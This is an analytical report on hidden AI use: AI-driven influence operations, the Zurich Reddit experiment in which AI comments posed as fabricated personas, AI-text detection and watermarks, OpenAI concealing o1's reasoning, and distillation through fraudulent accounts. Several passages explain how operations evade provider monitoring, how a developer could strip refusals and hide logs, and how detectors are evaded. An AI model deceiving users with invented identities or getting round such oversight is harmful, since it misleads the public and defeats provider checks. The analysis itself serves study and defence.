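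Lawfare describes a system that collects millions of pieces of data a day, builds psychological profiles and creates fake people to deliver messages. Researchers say the company GoLaxy used it during the 2020 Hong Kong protests and Taiwan's 2024 election. AI Incident Database's *GoLaxy GoPro* adds that the company reportedly tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in 2020. GoLaxy also had profiles of more than 2,000 American political figures and opinion leaders, according to GovConExec's *China Using AI Firms for Sophisticated Propaganda Campaigns*.

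The documents are strong evidence of what GoLaxy was trying to build and whom it was studying, but much weaker evidence of what it achieved, because a company seeking government work has reason to exaggerate. A profile of an American politician doesn't show that GoLaxy sent that person any propaganda. The Record says only that the company was "possibly" at work in the United States. It also reports that Brett Benson, one of the two researchers who revealed the documents, was very sceptical when he first saw them.

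GoLaxy's relationship with the Chinese government is also uncertain. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, but Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. Direct control may not be necessary, since the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes private companies as a built-in part of China's censorship and propaganda system.

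If GoLaxy did run a campaign in Hong Kong in 2020, its system remained unknown to the public for about five years. Like EternalBlue, it became known through a leak rather than its use.

### Have these operations had little effect?

Anthropic says that most of the content in its 2026 cases drew little or no real engagement. But it stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so these may have failed because Anthropic caught them early rather than because AI propaganda is weak. The companies also publish only selected cases. Anthropic says it chose the most notable ones, which should make the average operation look more impressive than it is.

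A more serious objection is that nobody can count the operations that went undetected. Suppose there are 100 operations and 20 of them have a real influence. If providers find half of the ineffective ones but only a tenth of the influential ones, they will report on 42 operations, only two of them influential. Readers would conclude that about 5% succeed when the true figure is 20%. An experiment on Reddit suggests that good operations can go unnoticed, since its AI-written comments fooled users until the researchers revealed the experiment.

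The opposite bias is also possible. More people have a chance to report a campaign that reaches millions, so successful mass campaigns may be easier to find than failed ones. This argument doesn't apply to private conversations like those with the Iranian activist's contacts, or to testimony written for a few diplomats.

Some evidence comes from an operation that didn't depend on the provider's model. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report that suggested the operation had gone ahead anyway. OpenAI found matching posts, but the YouTube videos had at most four views each and the most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108. According to the user's report, platforms had removed almost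 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

The same user reported that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them (less than 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. These figures are unusually informative because they come from the operators, who had no reason to understate their results. But they describe only one unit, which OpenAI learned about only because somebody there used ChatGPT.

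Rybar's tweets suggest why producing more text achieves so little. OpenAI found six that ChatGPT had written in response to the same request. The most successful, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views. The least successful, posted by an account with 827 followers, had 57. AI can write a tweet in seconds, but it can't build an audience as easily. Operators who already have an audience, such as state broadcasters, therefore have more to gain from AI than those who have to build one.

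An influence operation that gets little engagement can still do harm, such as silencing a critic, without anyone believing its propaganda. The Chinese user claimed that operators had provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm this, but X had restricted his account.

Researchers also lack a good way to measure changes in opinion. Wanless (2020), in *On Disinformation*, notes that the effects of influence operations are hard to measure and that most of what is known comes from social media companies' data. Covert operations are only part of AI propaganda. Daepp and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who fight propaganda in Taiwan and India, and people who create it in India. They found that deception was neither the main reason for using AI nor the main way it had an effect.

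In the cases that have become known, fake accounts posting AI-written text to the public have mostly failed to attract an audience. There is much less evidence about operations that target a few people or pass their material to news outlets people already trust.

### When the operator owns the model

An operator who uses ChatGPT or Claude depends on a company that can read the instructions, refuse them, ban the account and warn others. Running a model on one's own computers removes these obstacles. The Chinese user's reports described provincial teams experimenting with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download. GoLaxy uses DeepSeek too, according to SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign*.

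Some operators still choose a model whose provider monitors how it is used. The Chinese groups that campaigned against American data centres and tariffs used ChatGPT, even though OpenAI blocks access from China and local models were available. OpenAI doesn't know why. The groups may have found ChatGPT better or more convenient, and losing an account is a minor setback if the operator can open another.

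A developer that ran its own influence operation would control the logs that normally expose one, and it could remove the model's refusals. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most advanced models, using two influence campaigns. The finished model refused both from the start, so Anthropic measured its capabilities using a version with less training to avoid harm. That version was more capable than earlier models, but people still had to direct most of the steps. Employees might notice an operation run by their own company, so its secrecy would depend on how many of them could see the logs and whether they would be willing to speak out.

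Platforms would still see the accounts, but their responses vary. In a campaign known as Operation Overload, pro-Russian operators used free AI tools to make fake images and videos. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that Bluesky suspended 65% of the fake accounts, while X did very little. The operators also emailed some of their fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asked them to investigate, apparently hoping that a real news outlet would publish the material, even to debunk it.

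Some companies, such as Google with Gemini and YouTube, own both an AI model and a platform. Such a company could hide an operation from the model provider and the platform, the two observers best placed to connect a post with the person behind it. Outside researchers and the people it targeted could still see the posts and might work out that the accounts were fake, but they would have much more trouble proving who ran them or which model wrote the text.

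## AI work presented as human work

An organisation can hide that a result came from a private AI capability by having people sign the work, or by finding another plausible source for the same result. American police have long used the second method to hide their use of secret intelligence.

### Parallel construction

American investigators use the term "parallel construction" for building a second trail of evidence to conceal how they first learned something. The Reuters journalists Shiffman and Cooke revealed the practice in August 2013. They reported that the Special Operations Division, a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), was passing on tips from intercepts, wiretaps, informants and a huge database of phone records. One former agent described being told only to look for a certain vehicle at a certain truck stop. State police would then find an excuse to stop it and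 have a drug dog search it. After an arrest, the agents pretended that the investigation had begun with the traffic stop.

Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side* (2018), which draws on records from 95 criminal cases, explains why defendants rarely discover this. The US Supreme Court lets police stop a car for any traffic violation, whatever their real motive. The officer making the stop may not know why the DEA wants it, so questioning that officer in court reveals little.

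Unlike the Allies' wartime reconnaissance flights, a traffic stop produces evidence that can support a conviction without the original tip. The drugs are real and the driver usually did break a traffic rule, so nothing in the evidence reveals the secret source.

Human Rights Watch found that the secret came out in other ways. In New Mexico, an officer unaware of being recorded mentioned a "whisper stop from DEA" to a dispatcher. A defendant convicted in Arizona did not learn that the DEA had requested his stop until records emerged in a California court. Shiffman told Democracy Now! that he and Cooke had spoken to a dozen or more agents and obtained internal documents.

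A manual telling tax agents to leave the unit's tips out of court files was online in 2005 and 2006, according to a Reuters report quoted by the digital rights group EFF. The practice became widely known only when journalists explained it seven years later.

A senior DEA official told Reuters that agents used parallel construction every day, while a former intelligence lawyer told Human Rights Watch that it occurred in a small minority of cases. Nobody outside the government can determine how common it is by counting court cases, because successful disguises don't show up in them. But frequent large drug seizures could be a clue. Arthur Rizer, a former prosecutor who worked in the unit, thinks that when police find 20 kilograms of drugs in a car, the stop probably wasn't random.

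Officials defend the practice as a legal way to protect sources. Human Rights Watch objects that judges can't rule on surveillance they never hear about. It gives the example of police who identify a robbery suspect with flawed facial recognition software, send an informant to talk to the suspect, and tell the court that the case began with that conversation. The court would then not find out about the software or its mistakes.

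### An experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there state an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

The team's preliminary report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked. It randomly assigned each post it answered to one of three kinds of reply:

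- For generic replies, the AI saw only the post.
- For personalised replies, a second AI first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
- Community-aligned replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas in the past.

The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and an AI judge chose the best in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account then posted the winner, typically about 15 minutes after the original post. The researchers say one of them reviewed every comment.

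| Type of comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The generic replies did almost as well as those that used personal profiles, with no measurable difference between them. Imitating the forum's past winners seems to have made the AI less persuasive.

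The comparison with humans is less reliable. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it left out posts that were later deleted. The human figure covers everyone who replied directly to a post, however carelessly, while each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. But the personalised replies beat 99% of individual users who had made at least 30 comments, which means weak human replies can't explain the whole gap.

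The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%. That is well below the 17% and 18% in the report, though it isn't limited to the 478 posts. A delta also records a concession in an online debate, and the concession may not last. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, add that the study had no controls for bots or trolls, so the AI may sometimes have been persuading other AI.

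### Who noticed

According to the researchers, no forum user ever suggested that AI had written the comments. Alpert and Adams report, however, that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, though they say the order of events is unclear. AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), a copy of the announcement by the forum's volunteer moderators, lists the other 13 as still active.

Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company had detected many of the accounts. But he also said Reddit had not known about the experiment, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The company had apparently caught fake accounts without realising that they were connected or who ran them. It may have detected them by their behaviour rather than their writing.

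Users found out because the researchers wrote to the moderators on March 17, 2025, after collecting their data, and admitted what they had done. The moderators complained to the university and told users on April 26.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI-written comments. About 43% claimed a personal identity or experience, 75% cited outside sources and 93% challenged the other person's view. Earlier studies had found that most human arguments on the forum made no claim to authority. A user who saw only one or two of the comments could not have noticed this pattern. The pattern hasn't been tested as a way to detect AI comments, though, because Jaidka and Ahmed knew in advance that every comment came from AI and took their human comparison from other studies.

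### Was the experiment justified?

The accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. None of the people they argued with had agreed to take part, yet the team falsely told the profiling AI that users had given informed consent. The moderators also say that the university's ethics committee had approved arguments based on values, but that the team switched to personalised ones without asking the committee again.

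The researchers replied that the subject was important to society and that telling users would have made the study impossible. The university judged the risks minimal. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, who called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

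The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. That kind of test can measure persuasion, but it can't show whether unsuspecting readers notice AI, so the secrecy served a scientific purpose. Inventing a rape survivor is harder to defend, and so is profiling people for a gain too small to measure.

The ethics committee had advised the team to follow the platform's rules and inform participants as much as possible, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers apologised and will not publish the results. The released comments aren't labelled by type of reply or by the model that wrote them, so outsiders can't use them to redo the analysis.

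### Was it AI?

Someone who suspects hidden AI use might ask whether AI did the work, which model did it, or whether that model is better than any known one. Each question needs different evidence.

Most people can't tell whether AI wrote a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews earlier research, including six experiments in which 4,600 participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. People who use AI for writing every day do much better, but experience of marking essays seems to help less. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) describes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, so they mistook more than a third of the human texts for AI.

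Detection software is more accurate, though less so than its makers advertise. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) cites claimed accuracies of 99.98% for the commercial detector Pangram and 99.39% for GPTZero. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and found that Pangram had the highest overall score, 0.982 out of 1, followed by GPTZero at 0.909.

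The best detectors rarely label human writing as AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates for both detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested Pangram on 5,000 scientific abstracts that also predated ChatGPT, and it wrongly labelled one as AI-written.

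But detectors can miss almost all of a new model's text. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models rewrite human abstracts, then trained their own detectors to recognise the rewrites, with the false-positive rate on human abstracts set at 1%. Detectors trained on a company's earlier models usually caught more than 85% of the rewrites by the company's next model. However, they caught only 27% of GPT-5's rewrites and 4% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. Pangram also missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

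A private model could evade detection for longer, because outsiders have no samples of its writing to train a detector on. A specialised detector caught nearly 100% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites once its training data included that model's text. A single detector trained on text from all 23 models still missed a third of those rewrites.

General-purpose AI models can now also detect AI-written text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge a text from a simple prompt, with no examples or web search. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts. One author works for Pangram, but the result does not favor the company, since it shows that customers could use a chatbot instead.

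Desai and colleagues also tested whether models can recognise AI ideas that a person has put into their own words. In a small sample, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI's 98% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 72% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 30%. The human-worded texts were stories, so the figures may not apply to business plans or research ideas.

Newer models were much more accurate in this study. GPT-4o, from 2024, judged both wording and ideas correctly 27% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2, from 2025, and 91% for the best models of late 2026. A later model may therefore detect AI use in a text that passed as human work when it was published, and the author can't withdraw copies that other people have kept.

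Even a correct answer about whether AI wrote something may be hard to prove. In May 2026 critics accused a writer of using AI for a story that had reached the later stages of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Granta, the magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for asking. The writer was cleared and went on to win. The stakes can be high in research too. Nakajima and Mizuno report that one track of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened its 2026 submissions with the AI detector Pangram and rejected 178 of them, or 18.4%, without review.

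Developers can make their models' text easier to identify by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposes a method in which a program divides the vocabulary into two groups before each word and nudges the model towards one of them. If the groups are equal in size, a human writer will choose words from the favoured group about half the time. In a 200-word passage, 140 favoured words instead of the expected 100 would be 5.7 standard deviations above average, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

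A watermark can be stronger evidence of AI writing than a judgment about style, but only if the developer adds it and someone can check for it. A company that hides its own model has no reason to add a watermark or help others detect it. A watermark also marks only the wording, so it can't show that a person took an idea from a model.

### Which model was it?

Desai and colleagues asked models to name the company behind AI-written stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no model tested did better than 35% on texts from eight other companies. The models usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for OpenAI's GPT. Distillation may be the reason, since it can pass on a model's style along with its abilities.

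People have made similar guesses about anonymous models that companies release for testing. In April 2024 "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two unnamed models gave the better answer. Many users suspected the model was OpenAI's, and in May the company confirmed that it had tested GPT-4o there under a similar name. Quasar Alpha, which appeared on the OpenRouter platform in April 2025, was an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But such guesses can be wrong, as they were about Hunter Alpha.

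The companies identified these models themselves within about two weeks, so the cases don't show how long a determined developer could stay anonymous. Outsiders could also question the models freely, which gave them far more evidence than a few finished texts would have.

On Chatbot Arena, people can discover how good a model is before they know who made it, because enough votes can place an unnamed model above every known one. People may also recognize a model's maker without knowing how good the model is. A text in Claude's usual style may come from a version that anyone can buy or from a much stronger one that Anthropic has never released.

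### Results that would stand out under any name

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Alpöge found it with Claude. Anthropic did not want to hide Claude's role, but if Alpöge had published the proof without mentioning AI, mathematicians would still have learned at once that someone was able to solve a problem that had been open for 167 years.

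That alone would not have proved that AI was involved. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem largely in secret for seven years before announcing a proof in 1993, and people reasonably credited his talent and persistence. The length of the Riemann proof is better evidence. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and one person writing 1,000 lines a day would need more than 46 years to finish it. A 76,000-line version followed five days later. One person could write that in 76 days at the same pace, so on its own it would have been much weaker evidence of AI.

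Neither version could have shown whether the model was better than any known one. Alpöge guided the approach at first but said, in a remark Zvi Mowshowitz published, that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Outsiders could not have worked out from the proof alone how much Alpöge contributed, or whether the version of Claude involved was already on sale. But they would have had good reason to investigate, and Alpöge's employer would have been an obvious clue.

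Publishing a practical attack on a trusted cipher would attract the same kind of attention. Most work is less conspicuous. A legal memo, a piece of software or a market forecast can be very good without being better than the best human work, and one good forecast might be luck.

Proof that AI was involved in ordinary work reveals little about whether a company has a secret advantage, because AI use is already common. Nakajima and Mizuno cite estimates that AI had modified up to 22% of computer science papers by September 2024 and at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published that year. A company can say that it uses AI and still conceal that its model is better than everyone else's.

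### Volume and speed

AI authorship can be easier to detect across many texts than in one. Suppose a detector catches only 4% of a new model's texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. One flagged text is weak evidence, but out of 1,000 texts by the same author, the detector would flag about 40 if the model wrote them and about 10 if a person did. Chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large. This assumes that the detector's errors are independent, but it might repeatedly flag a person with an unusual style.

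Speed can also be a sign. One researcher who solved famous problems in several fields within a month would be harder to explain than one who solved a single problem after years of work. But fast work doesn't always come from a better model, since a company can run many copies of an ordinary one.

The Reddit experiment avoided both signs by spreading its activity across 34 accounts. Its 1,783 comments over about four months came to about 15 a day, but each account averaged only 52, or less than one every two days. Each account also won an average of four deltas, which a skilled human debater could manage. A single account with all 137 deltas would have been far more conspicuous.

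A company could divide credit for AI work among its staff so that nobody seemed impossibly productive. Each employee would know that the work wasn't their own, and any of them could reveal this.

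## OpenAI's o1, a model sold with its reasoning hidden

OpenAI announced what o1 could do and sold access to it, but hid the reasoning the model wrote before answering. This is nearly the opposite of a company that hides the capability itself by crediting its staff with an AI's work.

o1 was the first widely used "reasoning model". Before answering, it writes out a long working called a chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again.

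### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, to ChatGPT subscribers and trusted software developers on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported results on the AIME, a difficult maths exam for American high school students. The company's existing model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the problems. The full o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, and 93% when a scoring program picked the best of 1,000 attempts. The version on sale, o1-preview, solved 45%.

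Two charts showed o1's accuracy rising steadily as OpenAI used more computing power to train it and as the model reasoned longer about each problem. The charts plotted computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying the computing power rather than adding a fixed amount.

Customers saw only a model-written summary of o1's reasoning. OpenAI said it wanted to monitor the raw text for signs that a model was manipulating its user. For that to work, it could not train the model to keep its thoughts polite or compliant, and it did not want to show users impolite or noncompliant thoughts. It also cited "competitive advantage" as a reason for hiding the reasoning. Developers still paid for the hidden text, which Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI warned some users who tried to get the model to reveal its reasoning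 that they could lose access.

### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

The first public rival to o1 came out ten weeks after o1 did. The table shows the developers' reported scores on the 2024 AIME, with one attempt per problem.

| Released | Model | Developer | Days after o1-preview | AIME score | Downloadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 0 | 44.6% | No |
| November 20, 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 69 | 52.5% | No |
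| November 28, 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 77 | 50.0% | Yes |
| December 5, 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 84 | 79.2% | No |
| January 20, 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 130 | 77.5% | No |
| January 20, 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 130 | 79.8% | Yes |

R1 beat o1 on this exam by less than a tenth of a question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, below both o1 (75.7%) and o1-preview (73.3%). R1 had caught up with o1 in mathematics and nearly caught up in science. Users could read all of R1's reasoning, and anyone could download the model and train other models on its output.

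DeepSeek also explained how it had trained R1. It began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which learned to reason by trial and error without studying worked examples. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that R1-Zero earned rewards for meeting simple criteria, such as matching the known answer, writing code that ran correctly, and setting out its reasoning in the required format.

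The training method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt is then 1.73 standard deviations above average and each wrong one 0.58 below. Training makes the model more likely to produce text like the right attempts and less likely to produce text like the wrong ones. DeepSeek reported that this training raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0%.

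R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek addressed this by starting again with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and then repeating the trial-and-error training. It had the resulting model answer many questions, kept the best answers, and mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 training examples. A last round of trial and error made the model more helpful and less harmful.

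### What rivals could learn from

Although OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, its announcement showed rivals that long reasoning worked before they had even used the model. The charts suggested that using more computing power for reasoning would bring further gains. A research manager deciding where to put scarce processors no longer had to wonder whether the idea was a dead end.

OpenAI also gave hints about the method. It said that it used large-scale reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, and that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes and break down hard steps. It published o1-preview's full reasoning on several problems, so rivals could see what such text looked like. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, team members discussed how o1 backtracks. The interview's page introduces the model as a merger of language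 models with the kind of training behind AlphaGo.

These hints left out the rewards, the data and the training algorithm, and rivals could easily guess wrong. Many outsiders suspected that o1 searched through branching lines of reasoning, as AlphaGo searches through moves, or that OpenAI had graded each step of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek tried both ideas and reported that neither had worked well for it.

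Rivals could also learn from o1's outputs, the final answers and summaries that customers received. Hiding the reasoning mattered most here because of how distillation works.

### How distillation works

A developer that wants to copy an ability from a stronger model, the "teacher", collects questions that exercise it, such as maths problems or programming tasks. It saves the teacher's replies and throws out the bad ones, for example by checking the answers or running the code. It then trains its own model, the "student", to predict each reply word by word from the question. After enough examples, the student gives replies similar to the teacher's, even on questions neither model has seen. The developer can then test the student and collect more examples of the kinds of questions it does badly on.

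A full chain of thought teaches the student the steps for solving a problem, while a bare answer such as "the answer is 204" teaches it very little about how to solve the next one. DeepSeek measured how much this can help using Qwen-32B, an Alibaba model much smaller than R1. Qwen-32B scored 47.0% on the AIME after training by trial and error, and 72.6% after training on R1's written reasoning.

In January 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a version of the same Qwen model on only 1,000 questions, along with the full reasoning Google's Gemini had written for them. Its AIME score rose from 27% to 50%. If o1's raw reasoning had been visible, anyone who collected it in bulk would have had similar training material from a stronger model.

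Hiding the reasoning does not stop distillation altogether. A rival can ask the teacher to grade the student's answers and use the grades as rewards in trial-and-error training. It can also show the teacher a finished answer and ask what reasoning might have led there. The student can learn from that reasoning if it's sound, even though it isn't the reasoning the teacher actually used.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allege

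In late January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had seen people it believed were linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in autumn 2024. OpenAI didn't publish the evidence.

DeepSeek gave its fullest reply that September, when the journal Nature published the company's paper on R1. DeepSeek said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. But it acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3, R1's underlying model, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 could have learned from those models indirectly. This could also explain why V3 sometimes told users it was ChatGPT.

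Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made more detailed allegations in February 2026. It accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

- MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, mostly about programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.
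- Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.
- DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000, or about 1% of the total. It had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind finished ones.

Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The prompts were also evidence of coordination, because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on requests that would look harmless alone, such as one to act as an expert data analyst. Distillers therefore face a trade-off like the one spyware customers face, since they need many answers but each request makes the pattern easier to detect.

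According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, about nine times as many as it had attributed to the other three companies together. At its peak, the alleged campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 850 per account.

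The US government supported the accusations in September 2026. An advisory by the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the "critical core" of their AI development. It recommends subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, which would make the data less useful but could also give innocent customers worse answers.

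Chinese replies have mostly attacked the motive behind the allegations. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and noted that distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is common but objects to competitors doing it through fraudulent accounts. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

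Anthropic has a motive to publicise the campaigns. It supports limits on chip exports to China, and it used its findings to argue that Chinese progress doesn't show that those limits have failed. But that motive isn't evidence that the campaigns didn't happen, and the account of MiniMax is specific enough to be hard to dismiss. Anthropic says it caught that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public plans.

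It is much less clear how far the copied answers improved anyone's model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured this across China's AI industry. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which only the accused companies could do. The closest outside evidence is about style. According to the advisory, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Desai and colleagues found that AI models asked to identify the source of Kimi K3's writing usually named Claude.

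### Did DeepSeek copy o1 or discover the method itself?

The advisory's evidence about R1 is weak. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and V3, and o1 isn't among them. According to Epoch AI's release dates, most of the 12 came out too late to have contributed to the original R1 of January 2025. Claude 3.7 came out that February, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly a "GPT-4 Mini" are old enough, and none of them was a reasoning model. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept developing V3 through the year.

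DeepSeek also had much of what it needed before o1 appeared. It had published GRPO in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, published work on the benefits of longer thinking that August. Moonshot released k1.5 on the same day as R1, with a similar method and a similar score, which suggests that the idea was within reach of several teams. Mark Chen, a head of research at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. He had little reason to exaggerate DeepSeek's independence, since OpenAI was about to accuse it of copying.

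Copied answers could still have helped. DeepSeek started R1's training with thousands of readable examples, which is one place another company's text might have entered, and OpenAI's undisclosed evidence may be stronger than anything made public. But copying o1's reasoning can't easily explain R1, because OpenAI never sold that reasoning and R1-Zero had reached 71% without any worked examples.

The announcement itself probably did more to shorten the delay. The R1 paper credits o1 with being first to show the benefits of longer reasoning, and Cottier found that publicity about GPT-3 had similarly sped up the development of similar models. Nobody can say how much the announcement shortened the delay, since DeepSeek was already working on mathematical reasoning and might have reached R1 a few months later without o1. The delay was most likely only 130 days because a capable team already had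 suitable tools and then learned from OpenAI that the approach was worth a large investment.

### How far behind downloadable models are now

The delay has stayed short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it from the first day a closed model on public sale had reached the downloadable model's score. By this measure, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, counting from the release of OpenAI's o1-preview. On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

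Other estimates are longer:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best downloadable model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking and other cybersecurity tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 7 months |

The October figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the May figure comes from the list of findings in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

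The estimates disagree partly because they cover different abilities, and a model can catch up in general ability while remaining weaker at finding and exploiting software flaws. Timing also matters, because an estimate made just after a major release will look smaller than one made just before the next. Barry's leading downloadable model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, because Moonshot did not release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro until November 4. Raschka's figure for Kimi was 64 days when it came out and grew by a day every day after that.

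The choice of test may matter even more. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 tests, that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public questions but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or by accident, and a distilled model may copy its teacher's strengths better on familiar problems than on new ones. If so, Raschka's three months is closer to the minimum lag than to the typical one.

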